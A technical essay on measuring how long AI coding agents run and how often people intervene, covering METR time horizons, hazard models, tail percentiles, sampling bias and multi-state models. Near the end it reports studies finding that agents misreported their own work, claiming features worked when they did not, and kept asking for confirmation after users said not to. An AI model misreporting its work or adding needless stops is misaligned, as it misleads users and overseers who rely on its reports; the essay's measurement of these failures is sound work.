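The time axis on METR's curve shows the size of the task, so the horizon is not a run length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A completion also lowers a run-length curve, whereas METR's curve counts a correctly completed task as survival and falls only with failure.

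METR (2026) estimated in a research note that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, none of which takes a person more than 30 hours. The chart ended with that measurement, so it has no estimates for models released in the second half of 2026. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon was doubling about every 131 days for models released since 2023.

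The choice of tasks alone can often change an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. The shape of the fitted curve also matters, and better results on short tasks can lower the estimated horizon. When METR's researcher changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which had lengthened the original horizon.

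### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results: an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute of work the task would take a person. The chance of success then halves each time the task grows by h, as with radioactive decay:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks and the agent has to get all of them right. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

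The model also predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon, h. Setting 2^(−t/h) to 0.8 gives t = 0.322h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, compared with the 19 minutes the model predicts. Ord judged the difference to be within the margin of error. The model fits human performance less well. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate there was above 20%.

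In the web version, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord adds that halving the hazard at every point in a task doubles every horizon. That holds if the hazard is constant, but if it falls during a task, halving it more than doubles the horizons. A constant hazard also means that the 50% and 80% horizons should grow at the same rate, and in METR's early data both doubled about every seven months. Later models may not fit this pattern. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. But METR changed its tasks and corrected a fitting error between the two measurements, and a comparison of two models is noisy.

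### Later fits suggest a falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) tested the half-life model by fitting a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k determines whether the hazard stays constant (k = 1), falls (k below 1) or rises (k above 1). Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the hazard at minute 60 is 60% lower than at minute 6. Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because of these results in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

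The Weibull curve does not clearly fit better than METR's log-logistic curve. Hamilton found that each curve fit better for seven models. When METR used both curves to predict results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, they did about equally well. The two curves agree closely near the 50% horizon but differ far from it. The table compares three curves with a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull and log-logistic curves also match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

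| | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.82 | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 52 seconds | 20 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 19 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 12% | 20% |

The gap can be much wider when analysts fit the curves to real data. Ord reports a 99% horizon under the Weibull that is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Neither curve therefore gives a dependable figure for anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99 times in 100.

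The kind of task also affects the decline. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks with varying numbers of steps. Success fell fastest on a cipher task, in which one wrong edit spoils everything after it. Task structure seemed to matter almost as much as the model.

### Mixing quick and slow runs

The hazard in pooled data can fall even if it stays constant within every individual run. Suppose 1,000 quick question-answering runs have a hazard of 1.0 per minute and 1,000 coding runs have a hazard of 0.1 per minute.

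| Minute | Quick runs still going | Slow runs still going | Pooled hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 368 | 905 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 135 | 819 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 50 | 741 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 7 | 607 | 0.11 |

At the start, the pooled hazard is halfway between 1.0 and 0.1. The quick runs soon end, and by minute 5 almost all the remaining runs are slow ones, so the pooled hazard has fallen by 80%. An analyst who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that each run becomes less likely to stop after the first few minutes.

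Logs of coding agents probably mix many runs with different hazards. In the SWE-chat data, 90% of Claude Code runs ended within a minute and a half. If all runs had the same constant hazard, 99.9% would have ended within three times as long, or four and a half minutes. Reaching 99.9% actually took 55 minutes, so the pooled hazard must fall steeply. A mix of short questions and long coding jobs could explain this without any change in how the agent behaves during a run.

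The falling hazard still helps predict how long a run will last. If all a user knows about a run is that it has lasted five minutes, it is most likely a slow one and will probably continue for a while. But keeping a quick run going for five minutes would not turn it into a slow one, so the pooled figure can't show that agents become more reliable as a run goes on.

The same problem affects the fits to METR's results. Ord noted in a 2025 footnote that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging them produces a falling hazard even when the hazard is constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such a mixture can produce any log-logistic curve with β of 1 or less. A model meets this condition exactly when its 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is right on the boundary, and Claude Opus 4.6 is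 well below it, with a ratio of about a tenth.

These curves are also compatible with hazards that rise during each task. Zhao shows that a Weibull fit to the whole suite gives only a lower limit on the shape parameter within a task. If the fitted value is 0.6, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks are a mixture of easier and harder ones, even at similar lengths. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if success depended only on the model and the task's length. They also found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute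 tasks. The two groups of tasks probably differ in ways other than length. Otherwise, reading this result as a survival curve would mean that agents almost never fail between the second minute of a task and the thirtieth.

### What repeated attempts can add

Repeated attempts at the same task can help to separate a mixture from a real change in the hazard. If the hazard within each task is constant, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on an equally demanding two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard falls during a task, the second hour adds less risk than the first, so the single task with the same success rate as two one-hour attempts will be longer than two hours. If the hazard rises, that task will be shorter than two hours.

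Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the leading models on the current suite, the match typically came at about 1.4 times the original length, which suggests a rising hazard. But this result depends on how METR set the task lengths. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the evidence for a rising hazard was not statistically clear for any of the ten leading models.

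All these analyses also assume that the first hour of a five-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR can't check this because each of its tasks has only one length. Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, in which each answer feeds into the next step. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains of 24 steps eight times each, then did the same with the chains extended to 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the 24-step chains, but in 573 of 800 at the 48-step chains. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was about 32 percentage points.

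The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, so the long chains were harder even where the steps were identical. If agent tasks behave the same way, success will fall faster with task length than it would from the accumulating risk of a single process. The hazard could then appear to rise within tasks in METR's data when it does not.

A more direct test is to record whether each step was right. In the first experiment, the share of attempts that got all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points below the minimum that a steady or falling hazard would allow, so the risk must have risen in the second half of at least some chains. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. Both models tested were fairly small and did arithmetic without tools,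 so the result may not apply to coding agents. But developers could run the same test on agents by building short and long versions of a task that begin the same way and checking the work at a fixed point.

### Agents deciding when to claim a reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* directly measures the hazard at each step of an experiment based on the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait or eat one marshmallow, which ended the run. Agents that waited to the end got two. The experiment included 84,540 runs from eight older or smaller models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers varied whether agents saw what others were doing, whether they had to question themselves before deciding, and what persona they had, such as a child who craves marshmallows.

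Agents claimed the reward early in 14,025 runs, or about 17%. About 6% of agents claimed it at the first step, and the risk of claiming was low after that. The restricted mean survival time, which is the average number of steps waited with each run capped at 20 steps, was 16.5. The paper also gives a median of about 17 steps, which is hard to interpret. It can't be the median for all runs, because more than 80% of agents never claimed. If it were the median for the agents that did claim, the restricted mean would have to be above 17.

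To find out what affected the hazard, the researchers turned each run into a set of rows, one for every step it reached, and marked the row in which the agent claimed. They then fitted a logistic regression to the rows:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + βx

In this equation, h is the hazard at step t, α_t is a separate baseline for each step, and x describes the model and the experimental conditions. Raising e to the power β gives an odds ratio. The odds ratio for a child persona compared with an adult one was 8.65. If an adult persona had a 1% chance of claiming at each step, a child persona would have about an 8% chance. Over 20 steps, 82% of adult personas and 19% of child personas would wait to the end. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds of claiming by a factor of 1.10, and seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference.

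This kind of regression can reduce the mixing problem if the log records what makes runs differ. In the example of quick and slow runs, the step effects α_t would fall without a term for the type of run and stay flat with one. In the marshmallow experiment, removing the personas largely eliminated the early spike in claims, so a minority of agents with impulsive personas probably caused much of the fall in the pooled hazard.

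The regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds of stopping by the same amount at every step, which is doubtful for differences between models. GPT-4o-mini had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, as did Llama-3.1-8B, whose hazard also rose after step 14. A single odds ratio between two of these models would not show the steps at which they differ most.

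Claiming is also the only event in the experiment. No person can interrupt, and an agent can't ask a question or finish the job early, so the results can't show how one kind of ending affects the chance of another. All claims are counted alike, although the agents' stated reasons changed over time. Agents cited impulse or craving for 43% of claims in the first six steps and 16% in the last six, when fatigue rose to 20%. Another 218 agents had misunderstood the rules, which is closer to a failure than to a decision. Stated reasons may not be the real causes, but the endings in a log of real runs can be observed, so an analyst can fit the same regression separately for each stopping cause. This might show that the overall hazard fell only because completions did, while the risk of failure stayed the same.

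## Long tails, sampling and a changing user base

The most widely quoted figure for run length, the 99.9th percentile, depends on very few runs. It can change by chance, because new users have arrived, or because an analyst collected the runs differently, even if the agent and its existing users behaved exactly as before.

### How precise is a 99.9th percentile?

In 100,000 runs, an average of 100 will last longer than the true 99.9th percentile. If the runs are independent, chance will usually move that number by no more than about 20, which is twice the square root of 100. The true percentile therefore probably lies between the 120th-longest and the 80th-longest run in the data. An analyst can read this interval from a sorted list without assuming anything about the shape of the tail.

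The width of the interval in minutes depends on the shape of the tail. In the data from Jellyfish Research, run length rises from 27 minutes at the 99th percentile to 94 minutes at the 99.9th. The table applies the same steepness to a 99.9th percentile measured at 45 minutes.

| Runs in the data | Runs past the 99.9th percentile, on average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | no upper limit |
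| 10,000 | 10 | 34 to 74 minutes |
| 100,000 | 100 | 41 to 51 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 44 to 47 minutes |

With 1,000 runs, there is a 37% chance that none lasts longer than the true 99.9th percentile, so that percentile could be much higher than the longest run observed.

SWE-chat contains about 229,000 prompts. If Claude Code's share of the prompts matches its 69% share of the sessions, about 158 Claude Code runs lasted longer than the 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes that Baumann and colleagues report. That is enough for a reasonable estimate over the whole eight months, but the same assumption gives only about 650 Claude Code runs a day, so a daily 99.9th percentile would be roughly the length of that day's longest run. Baumann and colleagues found that the tail fluctuated over time while the median stayed fairly stable, which could easily happen by chance.

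Zhu and colleagues have data on about 39,000 runs and report no percentile higher than the 99th. About 390 runs lie above that percentile, and only 39, from at most 43 people, would lie above the 99.9th.

All the intervals in the table are too narrow if a few users supply most of the long runs. Suppose the 100 longest of 100,000 runs come from ten users, with ten runs each. Including or omitting one of those users changes the number of long runs by ten, so the tail contains only about ten independent observations. The interval widens from 41–51 minutes to 34–74 minutes, the same as for 10,000 independent runs.

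Resampling by user, called a cluster bootstrap, allows for this. The analyst draws users at random from the list, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new list is as long as the original. Each draw adds all of that user's runs to the sample. The analyst then calculates the sample's 99.9th percentile, repeats the procedure a thousand times or more, and takes the range covering the middle 95% of the results.

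Each resample leaves out about 37% of users, so the method also shows when a figure depends on one person. If one user supplied 60 of the 100 runs over 45 minutes, more than a third of the resamples would contain none of that user's runs. In a typical resample without that user, the 99.9th percentile would be about 27 minutes.

The OpenAI study *The Shift to Agentic AI* resamples users to get confidence intervals for the kinds of task people give Codex. The same method would work for run length. Anthropic's intervals for how often people interrupt Claude Code are Wilson score intervals, which treat every run as independent. They are probably too narrow, because a person who interrupts one run is more likely to interrupt others.

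Sampling only a few sessions from each of many people reduces the problem. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions covers about 235,000 people, or fewer than two sessions each on average. In SWE-chat, 589 users supplied almost 18,000 sessions, or about 30 each. About 16% of those sessions come from a single repository, where colleagues probably share tools and habits, so it would be sensible to resample whole repositories as well.

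### What fills the tail

An hour-long run can be a finished project or a hung process. If one run in 2,000 (0.05%) hangs and nobody notices for an hour, hung runs make up half of the runs above the 99.9th percentile of run length.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, stalled runs could well be this common in the tail. Users interrupted 5% to 9% of runs, and 17% of those interruptions were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. That comes to about 9 to 15 runs in every thousand, while only one in a thousand lies beyond the 99.9th percentile. If one in twenty of these interruptions came after more than 45 minutes, those runs would make up about 40% to 80% of the tail. People may stop a stalled agent much sooner, but the published figures don't include the timing.

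In Jellyfish's data, runs longer than the 99.9th percentile averaged 0.40 commits (saved sets of code changes), compared with 0.02 for runs below the 90th. Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive. But an average of 0.40 means that at least six in ten of the longest runs had no commit. These runs also lasted at least 94 minutes, against a median of one minute for all runs, so they produced no more commits per minute than the short ones. A run without a commit can still be a success, for example if the user wanted an explanation or a test report.

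The researchers also looked at 341 of the longest sessions that built new features, after excluding agents that behaved like simple bots. They attribute much of the length to waiting for tests, data jobs and other companies' systems. Work on logins and permissions had the least idle time. The researchers inferred these reasons partly from the descriptions of the code changes, which are weak evidence of what an agent was doing minute by minute. Because the sample excludes bots, it can't show how much of the tail consists of them.

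The rule for idle time can also affect which runs reach the tail. *The Shift to Agentic AI* counts gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses as running time and excludes longer ones, because they usually mean that Codex is waiting for the user. This excludes a three-hour wait for a build if the agent is silent throughout, but includes all three hours if the agent checks on the build every 20 minutes.

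The tail is small enough to label by hand. In a batch of 100,000 runs, an analyst could assign a stopping cause to each of the 100 longest in a few days. If half were completions, the margin of error on that share would be about ten percentage points either way, and more if the runs came from a few users. Anthropic's researchers cannot read users' sessions for privacy reasons, so they would have to rely on a model's labels, but they could still publish the breakdown of stopping causes.

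### New users can shorten the tail

Suppose heavy users make 2% of all runs, 5% of their runs last more than 45 minutes, and nobody else has runs anywhere near that long. Then 2% × 5% = 0.1% of all runs exceed 45 minutes, so 45 minutes is the 99.9th percentile. Now suppose newcomers double the total number of runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Heavy users' runs | 20,000 | 20,000 |
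| Runs over 45 minutes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of all runs over 45 minutes | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 99.9th percentile | 45 minutes | about 35 minutes |

Now 10% of heavy users' runs exceed the 99.9th percentile, up from 5%. If their runs have a constant hazard of ending, the percentile is now about 35 minutes, ten minutes lower than before, even though nobody is behaving differently.

Something like this probably contributed to the fall Anthropic saw after mid-January 2026, as its user base doubled. Anthropic's first suggested explanation is that a larger and more varied population reshaped the distribution. This effect could easily be large enough to explain the fall. Elsewhere in the study, Anthropic puts the 99.9th percentile at about 42 minutes. If that was the level after the fall, newcomers in the example would need to add only about 22% more runs to produce it. A doubled user base could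 supply those runs even if each newcomer used the product much less than existing users did.

Anthropic's second explanation is that people returned from the holidays and replaced hobby projects with more tightly defined work. This would mean some of the earlier rise, which peaked at 45 minutes in early January, was seasonal. The researchers think a combination of causes is most likely, including some they haven't identified.

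Following a fixed cohort, such as everyone who was already using Claude Code in October, could help to separate the two explanations. The cohort's 99.9th percentile should stay level after mid-January if newcomers caused the fall, but drop if the end of the holidays did. It should also rise with the release of Opus 4.6 if the rebound that Latent Space describes came from the model rather than from another change in the user base.

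The same reasoning applies to the rise. Claude Code was already growing quickly in late 2025, and inexperienced new users would have held the percentile down. Established users' longest runs may therefore have lengthened by more than the published figures show.

However, cohorts change as people leave. For example, a cohort might have 100 heavy users and 900 light users, who all make the same number of runs. If 5% of the heavy users' runs last over 45 minutes and none of the light users' do, 0.5% of the cohort's runs are that long. If half of the light users then leave, heavy users make 100 of every 550 runs, and the share of long runs rises to 0.9%. Restricting the comparison to people who were active in every month avoids this, but the result describes only committed users.

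Analysts can keep everyone in the data by weighting the runs. In the table above, heavy users' share of runs falls from 2% to 1%. Counting each of their runs twice, and slightly reducing the weight of all the others, restores the 2% share and returns the percentile to 45 minutes. The analyst must define the groups by something other than run length, such as how many sessions a user had completed before the run.

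Public datasets can change in the same way between releases. From April to September 2026, SWE-chat grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The share of agents' code that ended up in users' commits rose from 44% to 59%. Better agents or a different set of contributors could explain this rise.

### Samples with too many or too few long runs

Suppose that 100 one-minute runs and one one-hour run start every minute. One-hour runs are then about 1% of all starts. At any given moment, however, 100 one-minute runs and 60 one-hour runs are in progress, so an analyst who takes a snapshot finds that 60/160 = 37.5% of the runs are one-hour runs. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. A run's chance of appearing in the snapshot is proportional to its length, so the mean length of the runs in it is

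mean of T² / mean of T

where T is the length of a run, counted from all starts. Here the true mean is 1.6 minutes and the snapshot mean is 23 minutes.

The bias would be substantial in real logs. The percentiles reported by Zhu and colleagues imply that the longest tenth of runs accounts for at least a third of all running time, so at least a third of the runs in a typical snapshot would come from that tenth.

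Other ways of collecting the same runs give different answers.

| How the analyst collects runs | One-hour runs in the sample |
|---|---|
| All runs, followed from their start | 1% |
| Runs in progress at one moment | 37.5% |
| A random sample of tool calls | 36% |
| Runs in progress at any time during a two-hour period | 1.5% |
| Runs that start and finish within a two-hour period | 0.5% |

The simplest way to avoid these biases is to choose runs when they start and follow each one until it stops. If only a snapshot is available, the analyst can wait for its runs to finish and weight each one by 1 divided by its length in minutes. This restores the true proportions, because the 60 one-hour runs then count as one run and the 100 one-minute runs still count as 100.

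The figure for tool calls assumes two calls in a one-minute run and 113 in a one-hour run, which are the median and the 99th percentile in Zhu and colleagues' data. Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual tool calls to study outside customers' agents, whose requests it can't link into runs. It warns that this overrepresents agents that make many calls in sequence. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. If coding runs average eleven calls and other runs average three, coding could make up half of all calls but about a fifth of all runs.

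Dividing each call's weight by the number of calls in its run would correct this, but Anthropic lacks the required link between calls. It could instead keep only the first tool call after each human message. Every run that uses tools has exactly one such call, and Anthropic's classifier already receives the conversation before each call. This would work less well where customers' software shortens the conversation history or writes messages that look human.

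Recording for a fixed period causes a milder version of the snapshot problem, because some runs were already going when recording began. A run that was 20 minutes old at that point is in the data only because it had not stopped earlier. Statisticians call this left truncation and correct it with delayed entry, which counts a run as at risk of stopping only from the age at which observation began. If this run stops at minute 35, it counts as at risk from minute 20 to minute 35.

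In the two-hour example, the analyst observes 12,120 runs reach the one-minute mark, and 12,000 of them stop there. The survival curve falls to 120/12,120, or about 1%, which is the correct share of one-hour runs. The older runs don't distort this step because they had already passed the one-minute mark when recording began.

The bias becomes serious when sessions last longer than the recording. In Zhu and colleagues' data, 1% of sessions stayed open for more than 206 hours. A 24-hour trace that includes every session open at any time that day is almost ten times as likely to catch a 206-hour session as one lasting a few minutes. Chang and colleagues analysed a one-day trace in which the median session was working for only 20% of its lifetime. If that trace includes sessions opened on earlier days, it may contain too many that people had left open and idle.

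Dropping unfinished runs has the opposite effect and makes the most recent runs look shorter. If an analyst closes a day's data at midnight, every six-hour run that began after 6 p.m. is still going. That is a quarter of such runs if people start them evenly through the day, and most of them if people leave agents to work overnight. A chart that drops these runs will show long runs declining at its right edge, and that decline will disappear when someone redraws the chart a day later. The analyst should keep the unfinished runs and treat them as censored.

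### Runs that never reach the data

None of these corrections can recover runs that had no chance of being recorded, such as those in SWE-chat's abandoned sessions, whose logs never become public. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if such sessions made up 20% of the true total and scored zero for success, the mean score would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 (0.80 × 73.2).

The missing sessions could make long runs look rarer or more common than they are, because people may abandon an agent after a wasted afternoon or after one bad minute. If the missing sessions contain 20% of all runs, and 1% of those runs lasted more than 55 minutes, the share of all runs over 55 minutes would be 0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 1% = 0.28%, nearly three times the 0.1% in the logs. If none of the missing runs lasted that long, the share would be 0.08%.

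The missing sessions probably include many interruptions. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 recorded sessions with the lowest success scores and found that one of the most common problems was users interrupting the agent and ending the session before it produced anything useful. If a developer had no other work to save from such a session, it would have left no public log.

Local session logs could show how much is missing. Claude Code and Codex save a log of every session on the user's computer by default, and Zhu and colleagues built their dataset from these logs. Researchers could ask a random sample of SWE-chat's contributors for their complete logs, count the sessions that never became public, and compare their lengths and stopping causes with those of the published ones. Developers who agree to share their failed sessions may differ from those who refuse, but even a modest sample would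 replace the assumed 20% with a measured figure.

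## Tasks with repeated stops and restarts

A single run is often only part of a task. A developer who interrupts an agent to name the right database usually wants it to carry on, and an agent that stops to ask a question is usually meant to continue once it has the answer. An analyst has to follow the task from one run to the next to find out whether it was completed and how much help it took. This is harder than timing runs, because one session may hold several tasks and one task may stretch over several sessions.

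### A model with four states

A task is always in one of four states: the agent is working on it, it is waiting for a person, the user has accepted the result, or it has failed. A task can move between working and waiting any number of times, but accepted and failed are final. Statisticians call this a multi-state model.

Each possible move between states has a transition rate, which works like a cause-specific hazard. If the rate is constant, it is calculated the same way, by dividing the number of moves by the time spent in the starting state. For example, if an agent works for a total of 14,300 minutes across 1,000 tasks and stops for a person 429 times, the rate from working to waiting is 429/14,300 = 0.03 per minute. Waiting time is excluded because a task that is already waiting can't stop for a person again until it restarts.

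The Aalen–Johansen method still works if the rates change over time. It gives the probability of being in each state at any time. *Joint analysis of duration of ventilation, length of intensive care, and mortality* applies it to COVID-19 patients in intensive care, with and without ventilators, over 28 days. If we plot the probability that an agent is working against time, the area under the curve up to minute 60 is the average number of minutes it works on a task in the first hour.

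Agents A and B from the earlier examples show how the model behaves. Assume for now that work resumes unchanged after every interruption or answer, and that users accept every completion. Whenever B is working, there is a 50% chance that the next stop is a completion, a 20% chance that it is a failure and a 30% chance that it is an interruption. After an interruption, B faces the same odds again, so its chance of eventually completing the task is

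0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.30² × 0.50 + … = 0.50 / (1 − 0.30) = 71%

The average number of interventions per task is 0.30 + 0.30² + … = 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. Agent A stops for a person 16% of the time, so it eventually completes 0.80/0.84 = 95% of its tasks, with 0.16/0.84 = 0.19 interventions per task.

Results by a given time also depend on how quickly people respond. The table assumes an average wait of five minutes.

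| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed within ten minutes | 79% | 34% |
| Failed within ten minutes | 4% | 13% |
| Working at ten minutes | 12% | 45% |
| Waiting for a person at ten minutes | 5% | 8% |
| Interventions per task within ten minutes | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Interventions per task in the end | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Average working time per task | 4.8 minutes | 14.3 minutes |
| Average waiting time per task | 1.0 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

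Agent B eventually needs more than twice as much help as the other agent, but after ten minutes the two seem to need almost the same amount. This is because over half of B's tasks are still unfinished at ten minutes, and many of them will need a person later.

### Counting interventions when some tasks are unfinished

Real logs contain tasks that are still open when the data end, so dividing interventions by tasks gives too low a figure. Cook and Lawless (1997) and Ghosh and Lin (2000) developed the standard estimate, according to *Efficient estimation of regression models for recurrent events* (2026). It extends cumulative incidence to events that can happen more than once:

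M(t) = the sum, over every intervention time up to t, of S just before that time × (interventions / unfinished tasks)

Here S is the probability that a task has not reached a final state, and M(t) is the average number of interventions per task by time t. Five invented tasks show the calculation.

| Minute | What happened | Unfinished tasks just before | S just after | Interventions per task so far |
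|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | intervention | 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | accepted | 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 5 | intervention | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | data end for one task | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 8 | accepted | 3 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 9 | intervention | 2 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 10 | intervention | 2 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 12 | accepted | 2 | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| 14 | failed | 1 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

A plain count gives 4/5 = 0.80, as if the task lost at minute 6 would have needed no help. Treating finished tasks as censored, as in the Kaplan–Meier error, is the opposite mistake. It leaves S out of the formula and gives 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.45, the number of interventions there would be if no task ever ended.

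Such choices can change a study's conclusion. *Pseudo-Likelihood Regression for the Marginal Rate of Recurrent Events* (2026) describes a re-analysis of COMPANION, a trial of heart-failure devices, in which a conclusion reversed once the analysts accounted for both repeated events and the events that prevented further ones.

A low number of interventions can also be a bad sign. If B's failure hazard rises from 0.02 to 0.10 per minute, its interventions fall from 0.43 to 0.20 per task because it more often fails before anyone intervenes. Its completion rate drops from 71% to 33%. *Causal inference for the expected number of recurrent events* (Baer, Strawderman and Ertefaie, 2023) avoids this problem by estimating the expected number of events and the survival curve together. Reports on agents should likewise give the completion rate alongside the number of interventions.

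### Why work seldom resumes unchanged

The calculations for A and B rely on the Markov assumption. *Multi-state models for investigating possible stages leading to bipolar disorder* explains that under this assumption, the rate of leaving a state depends neither on how long someone has been in it nor on which states they were in before. An agent that has just had its third correction would therefore have the same prospects as one that has just started.

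That is unlikely. Many interruptions supply missing context or a correction, which should help the agent afterwards. But an agent may also resume with files it has already damaged, or with a long history of failed attempts in its context. Some users give up. Changing what happens after an interruption gives the following results for B.

| After an interruption | B eventually completes | Interventions per task |
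|---|---|---|
| B resumes unchanged | 71% | 0.43 |
| B's completion hazard doubles | 75% | 0.38 |
| B's completion hazard halves | 67% | 0.50 |
| One user in three gives up | 63% | 0.38 |

The number of interventions falls to 0.38 both when corrections are useful and when users are discouraged, but B completes 75% of its tasks in the first case and 63% in the second.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, provide some evidence that breakdowns persist from one session to the next. They searched 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a developer's corrections or complaints revealed a breakdown. When a session had such an episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the earlier session had none. The gap doesn't prove that one breakdown leads to another, since some repositories may just be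 harder to work in. Mixing easier and harder cases also makes pooled hazards fall.

An analyst can relax the Markov assumption by splitting "working" into states such as "working, no help so far" and "working after one intervention", and estimating the rates for each. Splitting the data too finely leaves few tasks in each state. *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* describes a compromise for processes that are only partly non-Markov.

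### Completion, acceptance and correctness

The model so far assumes that users accept every completion, but in SWE-chat they often don't. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in 45.7% of prompts, and either interrupted or pushed back in 50.2%. The paper counts corrections, rejections of the work, and reports that something is broken as pushback. In a four-state model, pushback returns the task to "working", so a task can have several completions before the user accepts one.

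The pushback rate only approximates the share of completions that users reject. The labelling instructions count a change of requirements as a correction, even when the agent did exactly what the user had asked. The labels are also unreliable. If 21% of them are wrong, as in the researchers' test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 67%, depending on the direction of the errors. The last run in a session has no later prompt to classify, so it is unclear whether the user was satisfied or had given up.

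Tang and colleagues' figures show how much the definition matters. They found 0.051 episodes per user message in command-line tools, about a ninth of the pushback rate in SWE-chat, although their data include an early version of SWE-chat. They required quoted evidence of a breakdown, and a second check by a model removed almost half the candidate episodes. One episode can also cover several complaints.

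The most common problem users had to correct, in 38% of episodes, was that the agent broke an explicit instruction. In some cases, it kept asking for confirmation after the user had told it not to, so more clarification stops don't always mean better judgement. In 23% of episodes, the agent misreported its own work, for example by saying that a feature worked when it didn't. A log would record many of these runs as completions.

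Only 9.3% of the 16,118 episodes had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the user pushed back in 91.5% of those, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The self-correction figure is bound to be low because the study includes only problems that a developer complained about, so it misses mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed before anyone objected.

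How much agent-written code users keep is another sign of acceptance. In SWE-chat, users deleted about 30% of this code without committing it. They committed 59% of it overall, but 65% in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the committed code. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent may have done better work in these sessions, or users may have checked it less carefully.

Users can also accept work that is wrong. *SWE-JOURNEY* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 30 long coding tasks, with another model playing four types of user. Whenever the simulated user accepted a stage of the work as finished, the researchers tested the features it had asked for.

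| Simulated user | Dialogue turns per session | Tests passed when the user thought the stage was done |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coder | 13.6 | 20% |
| Product manager | 7.8 | 27% |
| New developer | 25.8 | 29% |
| Software architect | 25.9 | 78% |

The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed only 48% of the tests on average across the four simulated users. Product managers needed the fewest turns, but most of the features they accepted did not work. New developers and software architects used almost the same number of turns with very different results, so the content of a user's messages matters more than their number. Real people may be easier or harder to satisfy than simulated users, but the results are a good reason to check a sample of accepted work independently.

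### Interventions per session

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This count measures human help more directly than run length does, but the article doesn't define an intervention. If the count includes approvals of individual commands, staff could have lowered it just by changing their permission settings.

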